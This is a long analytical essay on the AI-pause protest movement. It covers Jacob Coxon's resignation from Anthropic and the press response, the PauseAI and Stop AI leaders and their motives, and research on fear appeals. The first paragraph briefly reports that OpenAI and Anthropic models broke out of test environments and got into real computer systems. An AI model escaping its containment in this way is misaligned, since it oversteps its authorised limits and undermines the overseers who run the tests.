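Timing explains much of why people listen to a warning. When Hinton left Google in 2023, most of the public was still amazed by ChatGPT, and there was no wider backlash to add weight to his warning. Fortune (2026) argues that this had changed by September 2026, citing polls in which opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. A more direct cause was the news that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends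 warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) describes the concern this caused about models going rogue. We cannot tell from a single resignation how much each of these mattered, but the hacking made Coxon's particular warning easier to believe, which anger about data centres would not do.

Critics had another explanation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry, and that he belonged to an organised network that chose its moment and knew how to handle the press. He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Goertzel nevertheless thought Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

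On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires made a more specific accusation. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm with many well-known AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. One source also said the firm had booked Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with the resignation. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the accusation on a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

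Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had already offered a milder account. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also told advocacy groups and asked them to share the news, but offered no proof. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made everything look more organised. Lambert called the episode "opportunistic media coordination" and doubted that anyone involved, including Coxon, knew how widely the posts would spread.

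This seems the most likely account. Coxon clearly planned some publicity, and the reports about DEY may well be true. But publicity alone cannot explain the reach of his posts, because Hitzig had a newspaper article too and it did not start a national argument. The planning also doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. The charge matters because people listened to Coxon as an insider speaking for himself. If he misled them about who was helping him, they have some reason to trust him less, a problem that a PauseAI organiser with a press officer would not have.

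Lambert raised a more serious objection than the one about publicity. He thought that working at a leading AI company distorts people's judgement, because they spend their days among colleagues with what he called "a religious energy". He agreed that many employees of these companies share Coxon's fears, though he was unsure whether they are a majority. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. If he is right that working there distorts judgement, a hundred worried employees are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same view separately.

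Other organisations quickly used the story. The consumer group Public Citizen cited it in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch After Dire Warnings*. *The New York Times* argued in an editorial that societies can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to. Mudd replied in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* that deciding is the hard part. Mudd borrowed an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. They may know that something could kill everyone without feeling the danger. This helps explain what a leader like Coxon adds, even though he offered no new argument about superintelligence. People can easily picture a young man giving up his job and his shares.

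### Bill Moyer's four roles

Bill Moyer, an American activist who trained campaigners for decades, thought a successful movement needs people in four roles. In *Doing Democracy* (2001), he and his co-authors describe the *citizen*, who appeals to values most people hold, which makes it hard for opponents to portray the movement as extreme. The *reformer* works through courts, parliaments and official bodies to turn public support into law. The *change agent* educates and organises ordinary people until a majority is involved. The *rebel* uses nonviolent direct action, often illegal, to force a neglected problem into public view.

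Each role can be played badly. A reformer can grow so close to officials that he starts explaining their constraints to the movement, and a rebel can become so attached to defiance that the public stops listening. Moyer also noticed that activists tend to despise the roles they don't play. Rebels think reformers have sold out, and reformers wish the rebels would stop protesting.

PauseAI follows this division of labour fairly closely. It takes the roles of change agent and citizen, recruiting volunteers and keeping its marches lawful and mainstream. It leaves most of the reformer's work to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI, although its volunteers do lobby their own representatives. It does not want rebels under its name. Elmore says she threw the founders of Stop AI out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. They then took on the rebel role at Stop AI, until its founding leadership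 broke up.

Keeping the roles in separate organisations protects PauseAI only if the public can tell the organisations apart. One commenter in an online discussion blamed PauseAI for protesters who had interrupted a talk with the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then corrected this after a friend explained that the protesters came from Stop AI. Elmore complained that Stop AI's founders had "basically" stolen PauseAI's name.

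Moyer's roles describe what someone is doing at a given moment better than they describe the person. Elmore's organisation acts as a citizen and reformer when it obeys the law and sends constituents to meet congressional staff, but Elmore herself behaves like a rebel towards people in AI safety.

### Elmore's criticism of people who join AI companies

In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving a large grantmaking organisation to work for Anthropic. In a long explanation of his decision, he said that companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant probability of destroying humanity's whole future. Elmore publicly called him a "sellout" and dismissed his explanation as "grade A cope".

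Elmore argues that AI companies offer high pay, interesting problems and admiration, and that for years people in AI safety congratulated friends who went to work there. She thinks employees who hope to change a company from inside badly underestimate these pressures. The company wins them over, and because they are clever, they find good reasons to stay. She doesn't think technical safety research excuses them, because she expects little of value from it until an outside authority has stopped the race. She has written that "it should hurt to work with AI companies" and that people should look for excuses not to do it.

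Shame could work here by making people expect to lose their friends' respect if they join Anthropic. Fewer people would then join, and those who did would have to defend the choice. A former OpenAI employee partly supported this in a reply to one of Elmore's posts, writing that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone, and that peer pressure affects even people who believe they are immune to it. If so, peer pressure could presumably also discourage people from joining. Other readers found Elmore's attacks clarifying, or said that her tone attracted people who were fed up with effective altruism's manners. But there is no good count of people who turned down or left a job because of her.

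The damage done by Elmore's tone is easier to see. One man who questioned it had worked with one of her staff on a project arguing for the same congressional outreach that PauseAI US does. Elmore accused him of threatening to stop caring about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. A colleague of his told her she was attacking the wrong target. Another commenter, undecided about a pause, said that being told "you are just wrong" made it harder to consider her argument.

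Votes on the effective altruists' forum suggest that readers objected more to her manner than to her message. Two comments in which she criticised the community's closeness to AI companies ended with net scores of 51 and 39, both high. A post in which she told readers that many of them were selling out ended with a net score of 3 after 60 votes, so it had nearly as many opponents as supporters.

Psychologists have found something similar among people who eat meat. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked some meat-eaters to imagine how vegetarians would judge their morals before rating vegetarians. This group rated vegetarians lower than the meat-eaters who gave their ratings first did. Expecting reproach was enough to lower their opinion of vegetarians, and Elmore reproaches her targets directly.

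Elmore replies that effective altruists were not supporting her anyway, so she has nothing to lose by offending them. She expects them to change their minds when a pause becomes popular, whatever she says. She thinks PauseAI should recruit from the general public, most of whom have never considered working at an AI company. This is a reasonable recruitment strategy, since members of the public who are worried about AI are unlikely to care how she speaks to Carlsmith.

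But the movement also depends on testimony from inside the companies. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all took jobs of the kind Elmore condemns, and the public listened to them because they had. If shame kept every worried person out of the industry, there would be fewer people to stop a reckless decision and none to report it. If it made worried employees hate the campaigners, they might stay quiet when they left. Shame is also most likely to work on conscientious people, who are the ones most needed at the companies if the companies are going to keep operating. Elmore would reply that worried employees have not slowed the race so far, and Amodei's response to Coxon gives this some support. Her position would therefore be strongest if she criticised the choice to join while making it easy and honourable to leave. Coxon's appeal to AI staff was closer to this than Elmore's one-word verdict on Carlsmith.

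### PauseAI after its founder

Staggenborg's 1988 study of American abortion-rights groups describes how enthusiasts in young movements often start groups with little formal structure and invent new tactics, while professional managers come later and write the procedures. The formal groups survive better once public interest fades, but they prefer established methods to disruptive ones. Weber had described the same change more generally, writing that followers of a charismatic leader create offices and rules so that the cause can outlast the leader.

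PauseAI has already gone through much of this. It began as Joep Meindertsma's project, and for a while joining it mostly meant joining him and a few friends. Fournes, who built up the French branch, is now chief executive. A national group that breaks the federation's charter can lose its licence to use PauseAI's name, but it keeps its volunteers, contacts and money.

Some older research supports this sort of control. William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 for *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Groups with formal structures and a single centre of power won more often than those without, and groups that split into factions usually lost. A politician who hears the same demand from constituents in Lyon and Stockholm can be fairly sure what the movement wants. Control also means that a volunteer who starts calling for sabotage cannot keep doing so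 in PauseAI's name for long.

Central control also has drawbacks. Local groups know things that a central office doesn't, such as whether a meeting about jobs or one about extinction will draw more people in their town, and a strict message makes it harder for them to use that knowledge. A mistake at the centre spreads to every country. The only formal penalty is severe, so the executive may tolerate a lot before using it.

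The federation has the least control over its message in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. PauseAI US planned to spend about $440,000 in 2026, more than twice what the whole federation had spent in an average year. It never came under the licence, and when the global organisation withdrew its endorsement, the organisation could not make Elmore change anything or stop using the name.

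A mistake from Elmore's early protests shows what can go wrong when one person does everything. In a press release for a demonstration at OpenAI, she confused the company's charter, which is meant to guide everything it does, with its usage policy, which it had just loosened to allow some military work. The release accused OpenAI of something much worse than it had done. When she noticed, she spent hours correcting every copy she could find, told the protesters' group chat, and decided that her first employee would check all future statements. One protester thought this was not enough and wanted effective altruists to set up some way to restrain her. Elmore refused, because PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and was not accountable to that community. She was right that the community had no authority over her, but this left her to judge whether she had done enough to correct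 her own error.

### When the press chooses the leaders

Journalists also decide who leads a movement. The sociologist Todd Gitlin had been president of Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the American student left in the 1960s. His book *The Whole World Is Watching* (1980) describes how reporters turned some of the student left's leaders into celebrities. The organisation distrusted leadership and replaced its officers every year, so reporters chose spokesmen for it themselves and preferred flamboyant ones. These people did not need the members' approval to stay famous, and some began performing for the cameras. Others found the attention unbearable and withdrew. Coverage also brought in thousands of recruits whose idea of the movement came from television, and the older members could not absorb them.

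Coxon's first week followed this pattern. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* said that he had gone from obscurity to being a notable critic of AI "literally overnight". No campaign had chosen him, and none could replace him or correct what he said. When Pirate Wires questioned his honesty, the campaigns that had gained from his warning could do little but wait.

Jo Freeman, a feminist who wrote about the women's movement in the early 1970s, thought groups brought this problem on themselves by refusing to appoint spokespeople. Reporters needed someone to quote, so they picked their own stars, whom other members then resented. PauseAI avoids that mistake because its chief executive and national directors can speak for it, and its members know who they are. But reporters will usually call someone who resigned from Anthropic yesterday before they call the director of a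 campaign.

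## Why leaders take up the cause

Reporters wanted to know who had helped Jacob Coxon so they could understand why he was speaking. People ask the same question about most of the movement's leaders, and it is easy to confuse what a leader says with what moved them. A stated reason is the answer a person gives when asked. A motive is what the person wants, including things they would rather not mention or have not noticed. A cause is anything without which they would not have acted, whether or not they are aware of it.

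Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, shows how a campaigner's stated reasons, her motives and the causes of her involvement can differ. The San Francisco Standard interviewed her outside Anthropic's office in September 2025 for *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. The reasons she gave were job losses, data privacy and data centres' energy use. But she had started to worry about AI only three months earlier, after meeting the activist Guido Reichstadter at a protest over immigration policy. That meeting was probably one cause of her involvement. Her motives may have included the worries she listed, loyalty to new friends, or both.

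Interviews are better evidence of people's stated reasons than of their motives. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. What people give up for a cause is usually better evidence of their motives than what they say in interviews.

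To find out why people take up a cause, researchers need to compare them with similar people who didn't. The sociologist Doug McAdam did this for Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. According to da Rui and Fournes, everyone who applied already believed in the campaign. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, not in how strongly they believed. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for AI campaigners, so most of what we know about them comes from their own accounts.

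### Moral shocks

McAdam's result doesn't explain why some people join movements in which they know nobody. The sociologist James Jasper explained this with "moral shocks", unexpected events or news that outrage people enough to make them inclined to act, such as learning that a company plans to build a nuclear plant nearby. In a 1995 study with Jane Poulsen, he found that shocks mattered more in recruiting animal rights protesters, while opponents of nuclear power more often joined through people they knew. Jasper did not think a shock was enough, because most people who experience one resign themselves to the situation. Those who act usually have values or experience that the shock connects with.

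### Five leaders' accounts

Joep Meindertsma was running a software company when he founded PauseAI. He had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve citizens in decision-making, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety, later published a conversation about the psychology of AI risk. Meindertsma said he had thought about the subject for seven years without being afraid and had decided not to work on it, a decision he now regrets. Then he saw GPT-4 and made himself imagine how things could go wrong in his own life. For about two months he cried every few days. He compares this to the grief of someone who has learned that they will probably die.

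Meaker (2023) spoke to him for *Safety First* during that period, when every goodbye to his parents or friends felt as if it could be the last. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. He says he feels hugely responsible, though he isn't sure he should, and that campaigning is much less fun than writing software.

Maxime Fournes took up the cause more deliberately. He had spent about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and had worked in quantitative finance. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* dates his alarm to the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, after which dangers that most people had thought were decades away looked much closer. He took a sabbatical, spent about six months working out where he could have the most impact, and joined PauseAI in November 2023, partly because so few people were doing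 this work. Replying to someone who wanted to help, Fournes wrote that it had taken him more than 30 years to snap out of cynicism and see that individuals can change history.

Holly Elmore gives a moral reason for her advocacy. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she writes that "deep in my bones I feel it is my duty" to help protect sentient creatures, including animals. This sense of duty predates her work on AI, and she previously worked on the welfare of wild animals. She says she started PauseAI US when she did because the 2023 pause letter showed her an approach that nobody was trying.

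Benjamin Schmidt, 30, who co-leads PauseAI's German chapter, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) traces his interest to his computer science degree, ten or twelve years ago. He thought then that superintelligence was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. ChatGPT made him doubt the 50-year estimate. About two years ago he worked with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and uncontrollable AI suddenly seemed close. He then noticed how few people were dealing with it.

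Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, was an activist long before he worried about AI. Democracy Now! describes him as a former Marine reservist who left the service after refusing to deploy to Iraq in 2003. In April 2022 he fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Two months later the US Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion, and he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington. He told viewers of his livestream that he would die for his 12-year-old daughter, and asked why other parents were not in the streets. DCist (2022) reported that he planned to found an organisation for illegal, nonviolent protest in defence of abortion rights.

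He turned to AI instead and held a hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025. In May 2026 he climbed the same bridge again, this time to protest both AI and the war in Iran, and stayed for five days. He had just attended an event about AI held by Senator Bernie Sanders. In Washingtonian's *DC’s “Bridge Guy” Speaks!* (2026) he says he had not planned the climb and that "something in my heart moved me to get up there". FOX 5 DC's *Protester comes down from Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge after nearly a week* reports that he left his job because he worried about the future of his two children and of humanity.

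### What the accounts have in common

Meindertsma, Fournes and Schmidt all worked with computers, and all acted after a new AI system made the danger seem closer. Meindertsma and Schmidt had known the basic argument for years. Jasper's idea of a moral shock therefore fits them only loosely. A moral shock produces outrage at a wrong, but they mostly describe fear, grief or a revised forecast. Reichstadter's reaction to the abortion ruling is a much better example, but that shock led him to a different cause.

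Several leaders also noticed that hardly anyone else was acting. Elmore saw an approach that no one had tried, Fournes saw one that was neglected, and Schmidt found that the people he had expected to deal with the problem did not exist. This reason is unusual, since people more often join a movement because their friends already have. It may be typical of founders, in which case it would become less common as the movement grows.

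They could also rearrange their working lives more easily than most people. Meindertsma ran his own company, Schmidt was a student, and Reichstadter told viewers in 2022 that as a contractor he could make time to climb bridges. A decade in a well-paid field presumably helped Fournes work for two years without a salary. McAdam called this sort of freedom "biographical availability". None of the five gives it as a reason for campaigning, but it could easily have contributed.

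The leaders differ more in their feelings and political histories. Meindertsma wept, while Fournes weighed his options. Reichstadter moves between causes and sees them all as cases of people passively accepting harm, whereas Schmidt became an activist because of AI.

These accounts cannot explain why so few people acted. Millions of people, including many programmers, tried ChatGPT that same winter, and hardly any became campaigners. The leaders are also describing their motives in hindsight, and people who change their lives tend to remember a clearer turning point than they noticed at the time. Meaker's article, for example, links Meindertsma's fear to ChatGPT rather than to GPT-4, which came out four months later.

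### What signers of the pause letter believed

There is better evidence about the experts who signed the 2023 pause letter, whom reporters often portrayed as fearing human extinction. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of them that spring why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest in writing.

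Almost nobody signed the letter hoping for a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. They signed because they agreed that companies were moving too fast and thought a famous letter would make people pay attention. Some hoped it would push governments to regulate. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" to be cautious without seeming to fall behind.

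They said they were worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Some also feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

The sample is small and leans towards MIT, and three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute. People with unusual reasons may have been more eager to explain themselves. The study also predates three years of AI advances and accidents, so it is a poor guide to what the same people think now. It does show that someone can sign a demand for a pause without believing that AI will kill everyone. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many experts feared extinction in 2023, though not how many wanted AI development to slow down.

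### Advertising and donors' money

Some critics think the talk of extinction is advertising. The technology writer Paris Marx has called apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound powerful and distracts from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes this view without sharing it. Fortune (2026) reports similar suspicions about warnings from the companies themselves, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public.

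This is a reasonable suspicion about executives, who can warn about a technology and keep selling it. In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, did not ask them to stop anything. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference".

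The theory is much less convincing about campaigners, because they want to stop the companies from building the product. PauseAI called a protest in Amsterdam for December 2025 to demand that ASML sell its chip-making machines only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence. Someone trying to promote AI companies would be unlikely to try to restrict their supply of chips. Coxon told Axios that he had given up his Anthropic shares. Campaigners may still advertise AI by accident if investors hear only that it is powerful, but that would not be their motive.

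Another explanation is that people say what donors will pay for. Fournes says the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024. Much of the institute's wealth came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Fournes also says that ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's. Staff at well-funded groups might lose their salaries if they concluded that the danger was small.

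But the founders of the street campaigns were not motivated by money. PauseAI's budget, by its own account, has been far too small to make many people rich. Somebody who wanted a comfortable career in AI safety would have done better in technical research. When PauseAI was running short of money in 2026, Fournes said that a new donation would extend its funds by about two months, and that if they ran out, it would go back to relying on volunteers. This suggests its leaders expected people to carry on without pay.

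Donors probably influence which leaders the public hears more than what those leaders believe. If donors fund people who already believe in extinction risk, those people can hire press officers while equally sincere people with other views cannot, so money can shape the debate without anyone lying.

### Status and belonging

One guest on Lex Fridman's podcast argued that fear of AI is really male status anxiety. As Koçak and colleagues set out the reasoning, AI smarter than these men threatens their status and identity, so they try to suppress it and then describe their own loss as a danger to everyone. This might explain some people's feelings, but it doesn't fit Elmore well, since she is a woman and leads PauseAI US. It also doesn't explain why men with as much intellectual status to lose, such as Yann LeCun, are not afraid.

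Belonging is a more plausible influence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community through its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found close networks, a shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned that members might come to think too much alike. Someone who joined such a community could make friends and earn respect by worrying about extinction, and could lose them if they stopped worrying.

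PauseAI's leaders more or less agree that belonging matters. Da Rui and Fournes want local groups to be places where caring about AI risk is ordinary, because they think this attracts people and keeps them. Their approach and Thomas Sorgen's meeting with Reichstadter both show that friendship can bring people into a movement whether or not the movement is right.

Belonging explains the founders less well. PauseAI did not exist until Meindertsma started it, and Elmore has offended much of the community whose approval she might have sought. Fournes says that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI, and he accepts that advocacy may have lower status than research. But leading a campaign brings its own kind of status, and a founder who began without any may later be reluctant to give it up.

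Wennerberg accepts that people who predict an AI apocalypse believe in it, but thinks many also enjoy imagining themselves in a glorious battle against machines. Ivanov lends this some support by calling AI safety "a lot of fun", although he was talking about the challenge of building a career. Meindertsma said that he wished he felt the same. Wennerberg is mainly criticising forecasters who write calmly about human extinction. He says nobody would accuse members of Stop AI of pretending, noting that police have arrested members for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters and that some lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland. These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but they don't rule out a desire for glory, since people will also suffer for that.

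### A secular apocalyptic faith

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer the most ambitious rival explanation. Gebru is a computer scientist whom Google dismissed after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. When she won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, *Alternativer Nobelpreis* (Bergt, 2026) described her as wanting AI that does not serve big corporations. Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future.

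A 2024 paper grouped longtermism with effective altruism, rationalism, transhumanism and three related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. According to the summary in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the paper traces these ideologies to the eugenics movement and its ideas about intelligence. It also compares them to Christianity and other religions, because all promise a paradise and threaten an apocalypse. A technology powerful enough to create the paradise could also destroy humanity, so believers try to build it first.

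Silva uses this history to explain why AI safety neglects racism. A language model sorted about 69,000 conference papers by title and abstract, and classed 2,182 as safety research. Only eight of those mentioned race. This is strong evidence of neglect, at least in abstracts, but much weaker evidence that eugenics explains it, since researchers who specialise in one problem often ignore others.

The religious comparison fits some of the movement's language. Fournes has said that companies are racing to build "a God-like entity" that will most likely kill everyone. During his hunger strike, Reichstadter told a fellow striker the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom if it held ten righteous people, and wondered whether there were ten people of integrity at Anthropic. The comparison also fits parts of the movement's history. Eliezer Yudkowsky came from the transhumanist movement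 and for years hoped to build a safe superintelligence himself.

But the theory predicts that believers will hurry to build the machine, which describes the founders of AI companies better than the people who blockade their offices. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which would prevent the promised paradise as well as the apocalypse. PauseAI fits the theory better because it would allow development once people knew how to do it safely, but its members can want that without believing in a machine paradise. Reichstadter's record fits older traditions of civil disobedience at least as well. Gebru and Torres may therefore be right about where much of the argument for extinction risk came from without having explained why people protest.

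### What a motive can and cannot show

None of these explanations would show that the warning is false. Someone selling fire alarms may have a selfish reason to say that a house's wiring is dangerous, but the way to find out is to inspect the wiring. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. People can also make this mistake in a campaigner's favour. Reichstadter's willingness to risk his life shows how strongly he believes in the danger, but he could be just as willing if he were wrong.

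Motives matter when listeners have to take someone's word for something. Suppose an employee reports that a company hid a failed safety test, which outsiders had thought was 10% likely. If she would make the report 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise their estimate to 50%. If she wanted attention so badly that she would make it 90% of the time either way, their estimate should stay at 10%.

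Readers who can check an argument for themselves can mostly ignore the writer's hopes and fears. But few people can judge every technical step, so most rely partly on the judgement of those who can. They have good reason to ask what those people would gain or lose by changing their minds. They should ask the same of people who say the danger is small, many of whom work for AI companies or own shares in them.

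People also have less need to trust an advocate when others confirm the advocate's claims. After Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, Coxon's motives mattered much less for judging whether AI researchers really feared extinction.

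## Whether alarm moves people or discourages them

A listener can believe every word of Jacob Coxon's warning and still do nothing about it. Some sympathisers even think that warnings like his put people off. One told PauseAI that a steady supply of them leaves audiences either too anxious to act or too jaded to listen. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Alarming forecasts frighten people.
2. Frightened people who see no remedy avoid the subject.
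3. Campaigners have no convincing remedy to offer.
4. So alarming forecasts discourage people from acting.

The conclusion that alarm discourages people could mean that they do less than if nobody had warned them, or only that they do less than they would after a milder message. The first is hard to believe about newcomers, because nearly all of them were doing nothing about AI beforehand. But a milder message might have recruited some of them, and too much alarm might wear down people who already volunteer.

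### Whether the forecasts frighten people

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled decades of experiments on such messages, most of them about health. In the 71 samples where researchers had asked people how afraid they felt, the average person who got the frightening message was more afraid than about 84% of those who got a milder one or none. Peace activists had read a more cautious account in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), which cited a correlation of only 0.36 between a message's fear content and how afraid its audience felt.

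Extinction by AI is probably harder to fear than cancer or a car crash. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* points out that people instinctively fear heights, sharp teeth and sudden loud noises, and that a superintelligence has none of these features. It adds that most people first respond with ridicule, denial or disbelief, and that fear often comes only after long thought. Joep Meindertsma, for example, thought about the subject calmly for seven years before he was afraid.

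In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about the harms AI already does. But concern expressed by ticking a box is much milder than fear. Warnings frighten some listeners, but probably not most people who hear the argument once.

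### Witte's model

The second premise has a long history. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave schoolchildren lectures on brushing their teeth, and the most frightening lecture was less effective than a much milder one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or forget the message and play down the danger.

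In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory of when this happens, the extended parallel process model. People first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message. Otherwise they become frightened and ask whether they are able to do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether doing it would help (response efficacy). If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger. If either is no, they control their fear instead, by denying the threat or avoiding any mention of it.

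In Witte's account, people accept a message because they judge the threat to be serious and the remedy to be good, while fear itself leads them to reject it. A campaigner therefore gains nothing by making an audience more afraid without changing either judgement.

Researchers have applied the model to many health problems. *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, a study of the COVID-19 outbreak, gives the usual rule that people protect themselves when they perceive more efficacy than threat, and avoid the subject when they perceive more threat than efficacy. But the two have no common unit, so it is unclear what "more" means. A researcher who sees people act can always say afterwards that they must have perceived more efficacy than threat. The model does make one prediction that could be proved wrong. If people's perceived efficacy stays at the same low level while the perceived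 threat keeps growing, they should eventually start doing less.

### One warning with two endings

Suppose PauseAI UK hands different leaflets to two groups of commuters. Both leaflets warn that companies are racing to build AI they don't know how to control, and that it could kill the reader and everyone they love within ten years. The first leaflet ends there. The second also invites the reader to the local library on Tuesday evening to write to their member of Parliament (MP), and offers to send an experienced volunteer with them if the MP agrees to meet.

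A commuter who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will throw away either leaflet. In Witte's terms, she has stopped at the first stage because she sees no threat, so offering a remedy won't change her mind.

A second commuter finds the warning believable. If he gets the first leaflet, he looks for something to do and finds nothing. He can still make himself feel better, perhaps by deciding that PauseAI is a cult or that somebody clever will sort it out. The second leaflet shows him that he can act, by going to a library and writing a letter. It is less clear that the letter would help. He would be right to distrust a claim that one letter will stop superintelligence, but he could believe that it might make an MP's office notice the subject. Staff of one Australian politician told a volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI before.

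### Experiments on fear appeals

Witte's model predicts that the second leaflet will do better, and most of the evidence supports this. Tannenbaum and colleagues collected 248 independent samples with 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a more frightening message than the other, and the researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, the more frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations (*d*) in the recommended direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received it scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could carry out the advice or that the advice worked, and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

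They also tested whether a message can be too frightening. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening version worked about as well as the middle one (*d* = −0.05, margin of error about 0.3). More fear brought no benefit, but there was no sign of the collapse that Janis and Feshbach's lectures had led people to expect.

The results of individual experiments vary much more than the averages. In an experiment on smoking by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, a threatening message had almost no effect on intentions when it included little about how to quit (−0.01) and a large effect when it included more (0.81). But in a study of exercise by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, the threat had the largest effect when it came with no reassurance (1.42), although each comparison involved only 40 people.

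Some researchers still think fear appeals are a bad idea. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued that such appeals work only in very rare cases. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as working. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

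Even Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, advised against relying on fear alone and recommended also teaching people the skills they need to change their behaviour (Medical Xpress, *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all*, 2015).

### Why health messages may be a poor guide

In the meta-analysis, frightening messages worked even without a statement about efficacy. This may not refute the second premise, because a message can leave out the remedy when the audience already knows it. Smokers, for example, already know that they could stop smoking, but few people who hear that AI might kill everyone have any idea what they could do about it. The experiments therefore provide much less evidence about how fear affects people who don't know of a remedy.

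The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article also objected that most experiments try to make calm people worry about something they had neglected. Graphic pictures of house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, but they don't help a person whose house is already burning. For ethical reasons, almost nobody has tested frightening messages on people who are already terrified. The objection probably applied better to nuclear war in the 1980s, when most Americans knew about the threat and tried not to think about it, than it does to AI, which many people have never seriously feared. It applies better to a campaign's own volunteers, who have heard the warning many times.

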